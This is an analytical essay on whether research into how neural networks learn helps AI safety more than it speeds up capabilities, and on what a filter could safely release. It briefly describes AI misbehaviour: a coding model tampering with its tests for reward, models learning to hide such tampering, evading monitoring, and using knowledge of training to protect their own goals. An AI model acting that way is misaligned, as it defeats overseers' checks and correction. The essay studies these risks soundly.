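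Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who has seen figures that outsiders can't check, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. But deep learning science has hardly addressed much of this kind of progress. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The improvement came largely from reinforcement learning. A compute-equivalent gain based on pretraining loss would be close to 1 for all three models, and theories of learning rates or scaling exponents explain little of the difference in their scores.

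Within pretraining, better data may have mattered more than better models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text gave a 12-fold efficiency gain on a set of fairly easy question-answering tests, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. Making both changes together gave about a 15-fold gain, well below the 44-fold gain expected if the two effects multiplied.

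This experiment starts after the transformer arrived, so it doesn't conflict with the 352-fold estimate. It also supports the finding that later changes to the model made only a modest difference at small scale. The data improvements came mostly from collecting more web pages and filtering them better, often with programs trained to predict which text would raise a model's scores. Researchers can find such filters by trial and error, without knowing why networks generalize.

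Patel and Han think work on models mattered mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable, by keeping big runs stable and fitting them into memory. They also suspect that careful filtering helps large models less, because such models can train on a lot of poor text without much harm. An earlier essay, *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), made a similar case for data but pointed to signs that changes to models, such as Muon, were starting to contribute more.

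### Adding up the cases

Three of the cases in the earlier sections arguably came at least partly from understanding and have estimates of the training compute they saved on language models: the scaling-law correction, μP and Muon. Multiplying the highest estimates (3.7, 2 and 1.9) gives a combined saving of a factor of about 14. The lowest defensible estimates are about 2.4 for the correction, 1 for μP, whose effect on the final model is uncertain, and 1.1 for Muon, which multiply to 2.6. On a log scale, a combined saving of 2.6 to 14 is between an eighth and a third of the 3,360-fold total, though Muon came too late to be part of that total.

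The true figure is probably in the lower half of the range, because methods used together tend to gain less than the product of their separate gains, and developers might soon have found some of them anyway. The estimate leaves out savings on tuning, failed runs and using a model, which may exceed the measured gains for μP, query-key normalization and the recall research. The table compares all the cases, with the transformer as a reference.

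| Case | Explanation came first | Recipe follows from it | Trial and error would not soon have found it | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling-law correction | yes, if measurement counts | yes | uncertain | 2.4 to 3.7 at 2023 budgets |
| μP | yes | yes | partly | up to 2, probably less; large saving on tuning |
| Batch normalization | apparently, but it was largely wrong | yes | uncertain | just over 2 in training steps; 14 with other changes |
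| Normalization before each block | no | no | no | 1.87 in a small model; more stable training |
| Query-key normalization | yes | yes | weakly | not measured; prevents failed runs |
| Dynamic Tanh | only as a description | only from that description | uncertain | no figure for training compute |
| Edge of stability | no recipe yet | no recipe yet | no recipe yet | none |
| Gradient noise scale | uncertain | yes | no | not measured; shorter runs |
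| Muon | yes, but it may be wrong | yes | uncertain | 1.1 to 1.9 |
| Grokking methods | yes, for some | partly | no gain to credit | large on toy tasks; none shown on large models |
| Recall tasks and H3 | yes | partly | uncertain | mainly lower cost of use |
| Transformer (for comparison) | no | no | not applicable | 352 at 2023 budgets, by extrapolation |

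## Whether the safety value outweighs the capability gains

Research into how networks learn has probably cut the compute needed to train language models by a factor of between 2.6 and 14. If cheaper training brings dangerous AI closer, that harms safety, but it is a reason to hold the research back only if the harm outweighs the research's benefits to safety. People who work on AI safety have argued about this for years, mainly over how much of the compute savings companies would have found on their own and whether safety work is short of knowledge or time.

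### What safety gets from the research

A developer who has fitted a scaling law can roughly predict a model's loss before paying to train it, which leaves time to prepare tests and safeguards. But the scaling law doesn't predict which abilities the model will have. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that when OpenAI published its models' losses in November 2026, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Governments would rather have forecasts of job losses or possible harms, and pretraining loss is hard to translate into either.

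Safety researchers also need small experiments that are representative of large ones, because few of them can afford to train a large model. Rules such as μP let them choose settings that make a small network train much like a large one. Without such rules, a worrying effect in a small model might come only from a bad learning rate, just as badly tuned small models distorted the first scaling law. But the fact that learning rates carry over from small models to large ones doesn't show that deception does.

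The benefit to interpretability is more distant. Simon and colleagues call the theory they hope for "learning mechanics", and compare it to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. Such a theory might explain why training produces the structures that interpretability researchers find. Their concrete goals for it include rigorous foundations for AI safety work and better tools for designing datasets. Developers would pay for those tools whether or not they cared about safety.

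This kind of theory has a weakness for safety. Simon and colleagues say the field mostly tries to predict coarse, average quantities accurately and puts less emphasis on worst-case guarantees. A model that behaves well in 99.99 percent of cases still misbehaves 1,000 times in ten million, and even an excellent prediction of its average loss may not help find those cases.

Some newer work targets bad behaviour more directly. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which has co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a formal framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. As a simplified example, suppose a coding model tampers with its tests in 10 percent of attempts and always gets full reward for it, while its honest attempts get full reward only half the time. If each round of training increased the two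 kinds of attempt in proportion to their average reward, tampering would rise to 18 percent of attempts after one round and 31 percent after two. A developer who could measure this pressure could correct the reward before tampering became common. The same measurement could show which rewards make useful behaviour spread fastest, so this research may also advance capabilities.

### Perplexity as a limit on AI

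Scaling research uses perplexity to measure how well a model predicts text, and in late 2026 this measure became the subject of a policy dispute. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI developers should use it to compare their progress and set shared safety standards. He proposed that developers adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

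Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Under their proposal, developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's measure, and the company's latest models score below 0.8, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). These must be losses, the logarithms of perplexity, because perplexity itself can't be lower than 1. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be.

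A limit on loss has one clear advantage over a limit on training compute. If training methods became six times as efficient every year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer held to a fixed amount of compute would have the equivalent of six times as much a year later. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, that would lower the avoidable loss by about 27 percent. Under a limit on loss, the same improvement would let the developer reach the limit sooner and more cheaply, but not go past it. Capability spillover would therefore do less damage among developers who kept to the agreement, though it would still help everyone else catch up.

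Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports with figures. The first is that loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

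Kaplan also considers the measure easy to game. Developers usually want good scores, but under a limit they would want to raise the loss without making the model worse. For example, a developer might train a model to be less confident. If it gave the right word a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.5, the loss on that word would rise from 0.69 to 0.92, but the word could still be its first choice.

The third drawback is that limiting only pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies held at a limit could use the time to find better ways to train.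 A limit might therefore increase the demand for deep learning science while making its results less dangerous for the moment.

Losses are also hard to compare between companies. Suppose two models give a page the same probability, for a total loss of 2,000, but one model's tokenizer splits the page into 1,000 tokens and the other's splits it into 800. Their losses per token are 2.0 and 2.5, although they predict the page equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would solve this, but companies also differ in their training data and test texts. Don't Worry About the Vase raises the possibility that OpenAI's own curve doesn't correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it had little held-out text.

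Even so, the curve was informative. It shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, then rapid improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. An outsider who watched only the products could not easily have told the two periods apart. Kaplan seems right to want to keep loss as one measure and add others: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Scaling research gave both companies a number they could publish and argue about, with modest spillover, since a competitor who learns how low OpenAI's loss is doesn't learn how to match it.

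### Whether to avoid side effects or accept them

For a long time, many alignment researchers hoped to advance alignment faster than capabilities. *What just happened?* describes how this aim began as a background consideration and gradually became more prominent. This aim did little to guide the early work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where researchers asked what they still couldn't solve even if the problem were far simpler.

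Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, thinks a safety project should make models safer than they would have become anyway, and shouldn't count as safety research if it mostly makes them more capable. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, including Hendrycks, turned this standard into a test for safety benchmarks. They consider verbal arguments about what counts as safety unreliable because people can make equally plausible ones for either side.

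The test first gives each model a capability score. Ren and colleagues collected results on 12 ordinary benchmarks, such as mathematics problems and medical exams, and calculated the weighted combination on which the models differed most (the first principal component). For 26 chat models, this single number accounted for 70.8 percent of the variation in results. They then ranked the models by capability and by their scores on a safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation:

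ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The following ranks are invented.

| Model | Rank in capability | Rank on safety benchmark A | Rank on safety benchmark B |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Q | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| R | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| S | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| T | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Correlation with capability | – | 80% | −30% |

Benchmark A mostly measures capability, so a company could raise its score by training a bigger model. That probably wouldn't work on benchmark B, where more capable models tend to be slightly less safe. Ren and colleagues treat a correlation below 40 percent between capability and benchmark score as low.

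Scores on two popular tests of alignment with human preferences were strongly correlated with capability. MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation questions, had a correlation of 78.7 percent with capability and 79.8 percent with training compute. For Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, the correlations were 62.1 and 61.5 percent. For comparison, ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. Ren and colleagues call it safetywashing when a company presents capability gains as progress on safety. They also found it hard to guess in advance which benchmarks would have a low correlation with capability.

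This test is useful against a company that advertises a larger model as a safer one, but it is a poor way to judge deep learning science. A theory of learning rates has no safety score to correlate with capability. Loss would very probably fail the test because it tracks capability, but a measure must track capability to be useful for limiting it. Ren and colleagues also warn that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. And the correlation describes existing models, so it can't show how much a new result would speed developers up.

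Others would accept some capability gains as a side effect. One researcher who asked colleagues to stop deliberately pushing the capability frontier made an exception for those who do so occasionally, and with regret, in alignment work. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has defended work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and is the usual example of alignment research that made AI products much better. A participant in a 2026 discussion noted that many alignment experiments teach companies something about the effects of training, so refusing all side effects would mean giving up a large part of the field.

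It is hard to decide which side effects are small enough to accept. A commenter on *a note about differential technological development* observed that most of the ways research might help alignment haven't happened yet, so a researcher can reach any conclusion about the balance. People who enjoy their work will tend to conclude that it does more good than harm. Measurements of past capability gains offer some protection against this bias, but there is no comparable unit for measuring safety benefits.

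### Whether companies would find the gains anyway

The 2026 discussion was about a related plan to speed up the AI skills that alignment research needs most, such as philosophical reasoning. One defender, who builds datasets to make models better at philosophy, argued that side effects on general capabilities are not a large worry. AI companies already work so hard on those capabilities that an outsider can barely add to them. If a new general training technique works, another researcher or a future model will find it soon.

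By this reasoning, abilities that companies are not trying to train are the more serious danger. A project that made models better at finding flaws in the safeguards around them could have a large effect, because nobody else is working on that ability. In deep learning science, a similar danger might be detailed knowledge of how training changes a model's goals, which a model could use to protect its own goals.

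The opponent of the plan replied that its supporters' claims seem to conflict. They believe the research is tractable and say companies have already taken the easy gains, yet they can't deny that the research overlaps with capabilities. If outsiders can make quick progress on something companies also want, some easy gains must remain. The defender answered with the example of Ainu, a language with very few living speakers. One of them could easily make language models much better at Ainu, because companies have had little reason to try.

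That answer works for a narrow skill but not for research on training, because every AI company wants cheaper training. The historical cases only partly support the redundancy argument. Engineers had moved layer normalization before anyone explained why it helped, and several groups could have found good batch sizes by trial and error. But well-funded companies trained models of the wrong size for two years, and Adam was the default optimizer for about ten years.

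A better version of the argument for deep learning science is that companies search hard for training recipes but have much less reason to pay for explanations of why they work. When the explanation comes after the recipe, as it did with normalization, safety researchers gain understanding and developers gain very little. The capability gains from this research are therefore probably more redundant than its safety benefits.

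### Shared bottlenecks and lost time

The opponent of the 2026 plan argued more broadly that AI systems are bad at alignment research and at ordinary AI research for many of the same reasons: they handle messy concepts poorly and are unreliable on tasks with no clear right answer. Fixing these weaknesses for safety research would therefore help ordinary AI research too. Techniques also spread beyond their original use. Asking a model to think step by step, which seemed like a harmless way to get better answers, also motivated new methods of training models to reason.

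Faster progress would harm every safety plan that needs time, including campaigns for a pause, technology to verify who is using how much compute, and fundraising for a promising new method. *A note about differential technological development* illustrates this with numbers. Suppose that aligning advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can split 900 of these into five-year pieces and work on them in parallel. The other 100 consist of four projects that take 25 years each, however many people join. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, all four projects can finish in time. A discovery that brings it two years closer would prevent all four from finishing in time, even if the same discovery completed the other 900 person-years at once.

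One reply is that this leaves out the safety research AI systems will do. If better systems speed up that research too, more of it gets done before the dangerous point, even if that point comes sooner. The opponent accepted this for some research but not for politics, since people trying to get a bill through Congress would gain little from having better models six months earlier. The opponent also expected trust to be the main obstacle by the time AI systems do high-stakes alignment research, because a more capable assistant doesn't help if nobody can tell whether it is honest.

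That last point counts in favour of deep learning science. Knowing how training shapes a model might help show whether people can trust it, while making the model better at philosophy does little to show this. A lack of this knowledge still holds back both capabilities and safety research, but the knowledge is more specifically useful for safety than a general increase in ability.

*Anti-Slop Interventions?* draws the opposite lesson from the bottlenecks that capability and safety research share. It takes seriously the possibility that the most likely route to disaster is AI that produces "slop", convincing but wrong work, including wrong solutions to alignment. In that case, capability researchers and safety researchers partly want the same thing. One commenter found this inconsistent, because an AI system that mostly produces slop is unlikely to be powerful enough to cause the disaster.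 If the commenter is right, improving such a system's reasoning would reduce its errors but also remove some of the protection that its weakness provides.

### Sorting research by its properties

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks much of this argument comes from applying the words "alignment" and "capabilities" to research when they mainly describe AI systems. Sorting research by its effects is hard because good ideas connect distant fields. Darwin's study of barnacles and finches led him to principles that govern all life, and a breakthrough in understanding neural networks would probably apply just as widely. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good, since those who expect alignment to be very difficult regard most existing work as useless or harmful.

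Ngo proposes two properties to look for instead. The first is attention to the worst case, meaning rare misbehaviour that may occur mainly when a model expects nobody to notice, whereas most machine learning research improves average performance. The second is a scientific approach that tries to understand a model's cognition as well as its behaviour. Ngo compares the field today with psychology in the 1950s, when behaviourists studied how rewards changed what animals did and excluded their mental states from study. Research is closest to alignment when it has both properties and closest to capabilities when it has neither.

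Much of deep learning science does poorly by this standard. The theory that Simon and colleagues describe is scientific, but it concerns averages, and it describes how training proceeds more than what a trained model computes. Ngo expects most research on understanding optimizers to help people build better optimizers, not understand the resulting models. Nanda and colleagues' discovery of a rotation circuit in a network trained on modular addition does better, because it explains how the network reaches its answers.

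The historical cases don't fully fit the proposal. Research on the edge of stability concerns the theory of optimizers, but after five years it has not produced a better optimizer. Induction heads came from research on cognition and helped inspire H3, whose relatives are now in large language models. Ngo's two properties are meant to identify research that is valuable for alignment, and such research can still have side effects, so these cases are not a decisive objection. But a reviewer couldn't use the two properties alone to predict spillover.

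In the discussion, one participant preferred to define alignment research by its goal, since people usually state their motives and motives are easier to judge than distant effects. Ngo answered that under that definition, a reader could study all the work of Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability, and still not know whether it was alignment research. He added that giving grants to people who express the right motives would favour insiders, and that many great discoveries came from people who were curious about their subject. Another critic thought Ngo emphasised deep learning too much, because a safer route to AI might use a different technology that people understand from the start.

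### A simple model of the trade

A small calculation shows how these disagreements change the verdict. Suppose a result would bring dangerous AI x months closer if nobody else were going to find it, and would put the safety work that can use it y months ahead. Let r be the share of the capability gain that companies would have found anyway. Let s be the share of safety work, weighted by importance, that needs time and not knowledge, and so gets nothing from the result. The average change in safety's lead is then

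M = (1 − s)y − (1 − r)x

The result is worth having if M is positive, which requires y/x to be greater than (1 − r)/(1 − s).

Past gains give a rough idea of x. If training methods improve sixfold a year, a 2.4-fold gain, the low estimate for the scaling-law correction, equals 12 × ln(2.4)/ln(6), or about 5.9 months of progress in methods. Developers also increase their compute. If compute grew fourfold a year, the combined growth would be 24-fold, and the same gain would bring a given model only about 3.3 months closer. A 1.1-fold gain, the low estimate for Muon, would bring it about 11 days closer. In the table, x is 3 months and y is 2, so that the result at first appears to help capabilities more than safety.

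| Gain companies would have found anyway, r | Safety work that needs time, s | Change in safety's lead, M |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | −1.0 months |
| 80% | 0% | +1.4 months |
| 0% | 80% | −2.6 months |
| 80% | 80% | −0.2 months |

High redundancy reverses the conclusion if safety research is limited by a lack of knowledge, but even 80 percent redundancy is not quite enough to reverse it if the limit is mostly a lack of time.

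An average can mislead if several pieces of safety work all have to succeed. Suppose dangerous AI is 120 months away, a treaty will take 100 months and a method for checking models will take 121. With x at 3, y at 2 and r at 80 percent, the result brings AI forward to 119.4 months and the method to 119, so the treaty and the method are both ready before dangerous AI arrives. If the treaty instead took 119.5 months and the method 100, the same result would make the treaty about three days late, and speeding up the method wouldn't help because it would have been ready in time anyway.

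No one has measured y for any of the cases, and estimates of s depend on how much a person expects from politics compared with technical research. The capability gains are better known. Most past gains were worth a few months at most, and companies would have found some of them anyway, so the case for holding back the whole field is weak, particularly for work that explains existing methods. The case is stronger for withholding a specific recipe with a large and growing gain, because x is high and safety researchers may not need the recipe, in which case withholding it would lower x without lowering y. But safety researchers do need some recipes, such as the learning-rate rules of μP for their small experiments, and withholding those would lower both x and y.

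## Which research results a filter could release

The results most worth withholding are training recipes that bring large gains and that safety researchers don't need. A filter can withhold them only if the parts of a result that matter for safety are useful without the rest (the premise of separability), and if readers can't easily rebuild the withheld parts from the released ones. Both conditions depend on how a result is published. For example, a laboratory that has fitted a scaling law could publish the whole formula or only answer questions about planned models.

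### How much each kind of output gives away

The ranking below runs from least to most revealing. It comes from no published source.

| Output | Example | What a reader gains |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no verdict | whether a planned run will stay stable | at most one bit of information |
| Single prediction | the final loss of one planned model | one point on an unknown curve |
| Impossibility result or refuted hypothesis | batch normalization does not work by stabilizing layer inputs | a direction to avoid |
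| Diagnostic test | multi-query associative recall | a cheap score to improve |
| Explanation | training makes weight changes line up with the inputs | the recipe, if it follows in a few steps |
| Formula with coefficients | the fitted Chinchilla formula | the recipe and every forecast |
| Working code | the program for Muon | everything, including details that papers leave out |

This order has exceptions because good recipes can be very short. Five three-digit constants contain about 50 bits of information, and a yes-or-no verdict contains at most one. But one bit is enough to answer whether transformers train better with normalization before each block, a change that gave a 1.87-fold gain in a small model. A verdict can be the whole recipe for a reader who already has a short list of candidate methods, so the filter's operator has to judge the question as well as the answer.

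Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, tested how much various descriptions of a training recipe reveal. For each of 19 successive improvements from the public contest in which Muon first appeared, they gave AI agents the previous training program and measured how much of the speedup the agents could recover. If people had cut the training time from 10 minutes to 8 and an agent cut it to 9, the agent would have recovered half the speedup.

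Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20 percent on average. Agents based on OpenAI's o3-mini recovered about 40 percent when they had pseudocode, an outline of the new program. They recovered 16 to 26 percent from a description in words and 12 to 25 percent from a summary styled as a short paper. The pattern was less regular for other models, and DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none. These models all date from early 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are out of date, but the results suggest that a text close to working code is more useful for reproducing a result than one that only describes the idea.

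Newer models still have trouble rebuilding a method. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one they had never seen. After an adjustment for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5's brought no improvement. Models that had memorized the original paper or received its text also fell short of the human method's score. A paper therefore doesn't yet give an AI agent everything it needs to rebuild a method, though a skilled engineer may be able to do more with it.

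Withholding a training method protects less as AI models get better at finding such methods themselves. In *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, Claude Fable 5 did best of three models at speeding up the training of a small image classifier. When the company Prime Intellect gave recent models a research task without internet access, none produced a fundamentally new method, and the ingredients of their best results resembled published ones. Withheld methods that closely resemble published work are therefore probably the easiest to rebuild.

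### Recovering a scaling law from its predictions

Suppose a laboratory keeps the Chinchilla formula secret but predicts the loss of any model that a user describes. The formula,

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

has five unknown constants, and five well-chosen questions are enough to find them. The answers below come from the corrected constants that Besiroglu and colleagues published.

| Weights, N | Training tokens, D | Predicted loss |
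|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10 billion | 2.6327 |
| 10 billion | 10 billion | 2.4359 |
| 100 billion | 10 billion | 2.3475 |
| 1 billion | 100 billion | 2.3718 |
| 1 billion | 1 trillion | 2.2594 |

The top three models use the same amount of data, so E and the data penalty cancel when the user subtracts one loss from another:

L(N) − L(10N) = A N^(−α) (1 − 10^(−α))

L(10N) − L(100N) = A N^(−α) 10^(−α) (1 − 10^(−α))

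Dividing the first difference by the second gives 10^α. From the table, 10^α = 0.1968/0.0884 = 2.226, so α is 0.348. The same calculation for the three models with one billion weights gives 10^β = 0.2609/0.1124 = 2.321, so β is 0.366. Substituting the exponents into the differences gives A ≈ 480 and B ≈ 2,080, and subtracting both penalties from any of the losses gives E ≈ 1.817. The published values are A = 482, B = 2,085 and E = 1.8172.

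A real service might base its answers on a more complicated formula, in which case five answers would give only an approximation. The five questions above form an L when plotted by model size and data. When *Skaling* fitted the Chinchilla formula to an L-shaped selection from one large set of runs, the prediction error far outside the fitted range was about four times as large as with the full set. But *Skaling*'s own formula did no worse on the L-shaped selection, so a user with a better formula could avoid much of this error.

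### What rounding and limits on questions can hide

Rounding the answers to two decimals makes the exponents much less certain. The five losses become 2.63, 2.44, 2.35, 2.37 and 2.26, and the user would calculate α = 0.32 and β = 0.37 from them. The true α could lie anywhere from 0.26 to 0.40, and the true β from 0.32 to 0.43. The exponent a, which sets how fast the best model size grows with compute, could be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.62.

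But a user with unlimited questions can undo the rounding. Near one billion weights, the loss falls by 0.01 when the model grows by about 8 percent. The user can search for the size at which the answer changes from 2.63 to 2.62, where the unrounded loss must be 2.625. Halving the range of sizes seven times finds a size whose loss is within 0.0001 of that value, so about 40 rounded answers are as good as five exact ones. Yes-or-no verdicts have the same weakness. A user who knows that a loss is between 2 and 3 can find it to four decimals with 14 questions such as "Is it below 2.5?", and can find all five losses with 70.

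Adding random errors doesn't hide much either if the filter gives enough answers. Besiroglu and colleagues could read the original losses from the colours only to within about 0.01, but with 240 runs they could estimate α, β and a with standard errors of about 0.02.

A developer who only wants the recipe doesn't need the constants. Suppose the developer has Gopher's compute budget and asks about three ways to use it.

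| Weights | Training tokens | Exact answer | Rounded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5 billion | 4.8 trillion | 1.9971 | 2.00 |
| 70 billion | 1.2 trillion | 1.9782 | 1.98 |
| 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.9996 | 2.00 |

Near its lowest point, the loss is roughly a parabola in the logarithm of model size. If L₁, L₂ and L₃ are the losses from the smallest model to the largest, the lowest point is at 70 × 4^s billion weights, where

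s = (L₁ − L₃) / (2(L₁ − 2L₂ + L₃))

The exact answers give s = −0.03 and a best size of 67 billion weights, while the rounded ones give 70 billion, the size of Chinchilla. In the worst case, rounding would shift the estimate to 56 or 88 billion, and the resulting model's loss would be less than 0.001 above the minimum. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested how the original results respond to various perturbations and likewise concluded that the advice about dividing compute is robust.

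Rounding the answers to one decimal place would make all three 2.0 and hide the recipe from anyone who asks only a few questions. It would also hide the difference between Gopher and the clearly more capable Chinchilla, so the forecasts would be of little use for planning safeguards.

A strict limit on questions works better, because a safety team preparing for one training run needs only one prediction. If each developer could ask about only one planned run, none could find the best split alone. But three developers could still pool their answers, and any company that publishes a model's size, training data and loss gives everyone another answer.

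A single prediction about a very large model can also reveal information about the rest of the curve. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) studies formulas that fit the same small training runs almost equally well. In one artificial dataset, two fits were within 1 percent of the best possible one, but when extrapolated to 300 times the range of the data, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 74.6. In four real datasets, estimates from fits at least as good as the standard procedure's differed by factors of 14 to 146. A developer with results from small runs could use one reliable prediction for a large model to rule out many of these fits.

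A safer option is to release the loss as a function of compute alone, assuming the best split:

L(C) = E + K C^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α+β) ≈ 0.178

None of this curve's three constants gives the split. Since a = γ/α, the same curve would result if the best model size grew as C^0.71 (with α = 0.25) or as C^0.36 (with α = 0.5). A government could use the curve to forecast the loss of a well-trained model at the next compute budget, which means much of the safety value could be released without the recipe. The forecast loss would be too low for developers who still divide their compute badly.

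The operator would also have to keep the underlying measurements out of the published files. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) describes a program that reads data from charts stored as drawing instructions instead of pixels. It usually recovers three or four significant figures without human help. Sun and Xiao used it on the Chinchilla chart and independently reproduced a correction made by Besiroglu and colleagues, who had also found coefficients more precise than the printed ones in comments in the Chinchilla paper's source files.

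### Why μP has to be released whole

Safety researchers need μP's scaling rule for their small experiments, and the same rule makes tuning cheaper for developers, so no part of the result is useful only for safety.

Users of a service that supplied settings on request could soon work out the rule behind them. If it recommended a hidden-layer learning rate of 0.01 at width 256 and 0.0003 at width 8,192, a user could calculate the exponent as log(0.01/0.0003)/log(8,192/256), or about 1. Two questions for each kind of layer would reveal all the learning-rate rules. Restricting answers to small widths wouldn't help because the same exponent applies at large ones.

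The operator could still withhold settings that don't follow from the theory, such as those tuned separately for 13 kinds of module. Most safety experiments could do without them. But the operator must either release the main rule to everyone or withhold it from safety researchers too. Releasing it seems reasonable because it saved only a modest amount of compute in the final training run, though the filter would then have prevented nothing.

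### Explanations that contain little or no recipe

The theory of the edge of stability is much easier to release, since it has not led to a better way to train large models. Withholding it would have no known benefit and would deprive safety researchers of a tool for studying how an optimizer shapes a network. But an AI system that could test thousands of optimizers based on the theory might find a better training method that people have missed.

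The refutation of the first account of batch normalization is an even clearer case of a result that a filter could release. Engineers already had the method, and learning that it didn't work by stabilizing layer inputs gave them no new technique. The original account was largely wrong, but it would have been dangerous to release because the method followed from it. False explanations can also lead to gains, so a filter would have to check them too.

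The research on the rotation circuit in networks that learned modular addition is also mostly safe to release. Its main lesson for safety is that a new ability can form inside a network before it affects test results. That lesson doesn't depend on the methods for shortening the delay before grokking, so an operator could withhold those methods separately.

A filter should be more cautious about releasing findings on circuits in language models. If a circuit explains why one design outperforms another, developers can use it as a partial guide to designing better models, whatever the motive for finding it. Induction heads, for example, helped the developers of H3 decide what to build.

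### Tests that become design tools

Researchers first used synthetic recall tasks to find out what a layer could not do, but the tasks also gave engineers a score to improve. Engineers could change a layer, quickly rerun the test and keep the change if the score rose, so withholding H3 alone would have given little protection. Even a proof of a layer's limits helped designers. Arora and colleagues proved that layers with fixed filters must get wider as texts get longer, which suggested using filters that change with the input.

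One way to judge a diagnostic test is by what happens when a developer tries to improve a model's score on it. Improving recall produces a more capable model. If a test measures how often a model tampers with its own checks, a developer who reduces that number may get a safer model, or one that has learned to hide the tampering. The case for releasing tests of tampering is stronger, but the operator might keep some versions secret so that developers can't train directly on them.

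The recall tasks were particularly easy to use because they took little compute to run. When a score takes little compute to measure, automated search can use it to find a method without anyone understanding the problem. Researchers at Google had already found optimizers this way.

### Lion, a recipe without an explanation

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, found the optimizer Lion by searching through short programs. Each program was a list of statements that could use 45 common mathematical functions. The search began with 1,000 copies of AdamW. At each step, it picked two programs at random, copied the one with the better score, and added, deleted or altered a statement in the copy. The new program replaced the oldest one.

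The search scored a program by using it to train a small model, which took less than 20 minutes on one of Google's TPU chips. Each search ran on 100 chips for about three days and generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs, but tested only about a tenth of them because the rest were duplicates. The whole project took about 3,000 chip-days. Starting from AdamW and improving it step by step was essential. In a separate experiment, the best of two million randomly generated programs was much worse than AdamW.

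Many programs did well on the small tasks and then got worse on larger ones. Chen and colleagues therefore tested the promising programs on tasks 10 times as large, then 100 times as large, and dropped those that failed to beat the baseline. They simplified the winner by hand, removing functions such as arcsine and hyperbolic cosine that made no difference. What remained was

u = sign(0.9m + 0.1g)

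θ(new) = θ − η(u + λθ)

m(new) = 0.99m + 0.01g

where g is the gradient, m is a running average of past gradients, θ stands for the weights, η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of weight decay. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, so apart from weight decay every weight moves by the same amount. Lion stores one running average where AdamW stores two, which saves memory.

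The search had no model of people. It rearranged statements and compared scores, while people chose the functions and tasks and tidied up the result. An AI without human models could have done the same, and would not have needed a theory of learning.

Lion matched AdamW's accuracy with up to five times less compute when pretraining image classifiers, and up to 2.3 times less for image generators. It was up to twice as fast on two fairly small text collections. The gain disappeared in a more realistic test, in which language models with 1.1 billion to 7.5 billion weights trained on 300 billion tokens. Lion and the older optimizer Adafactor reached the same perplexity, though the models trained with Lion did slightly better on tests that supplied one worked example. Chen and colleagues also reported that Lion's advantage shrank with small batches.

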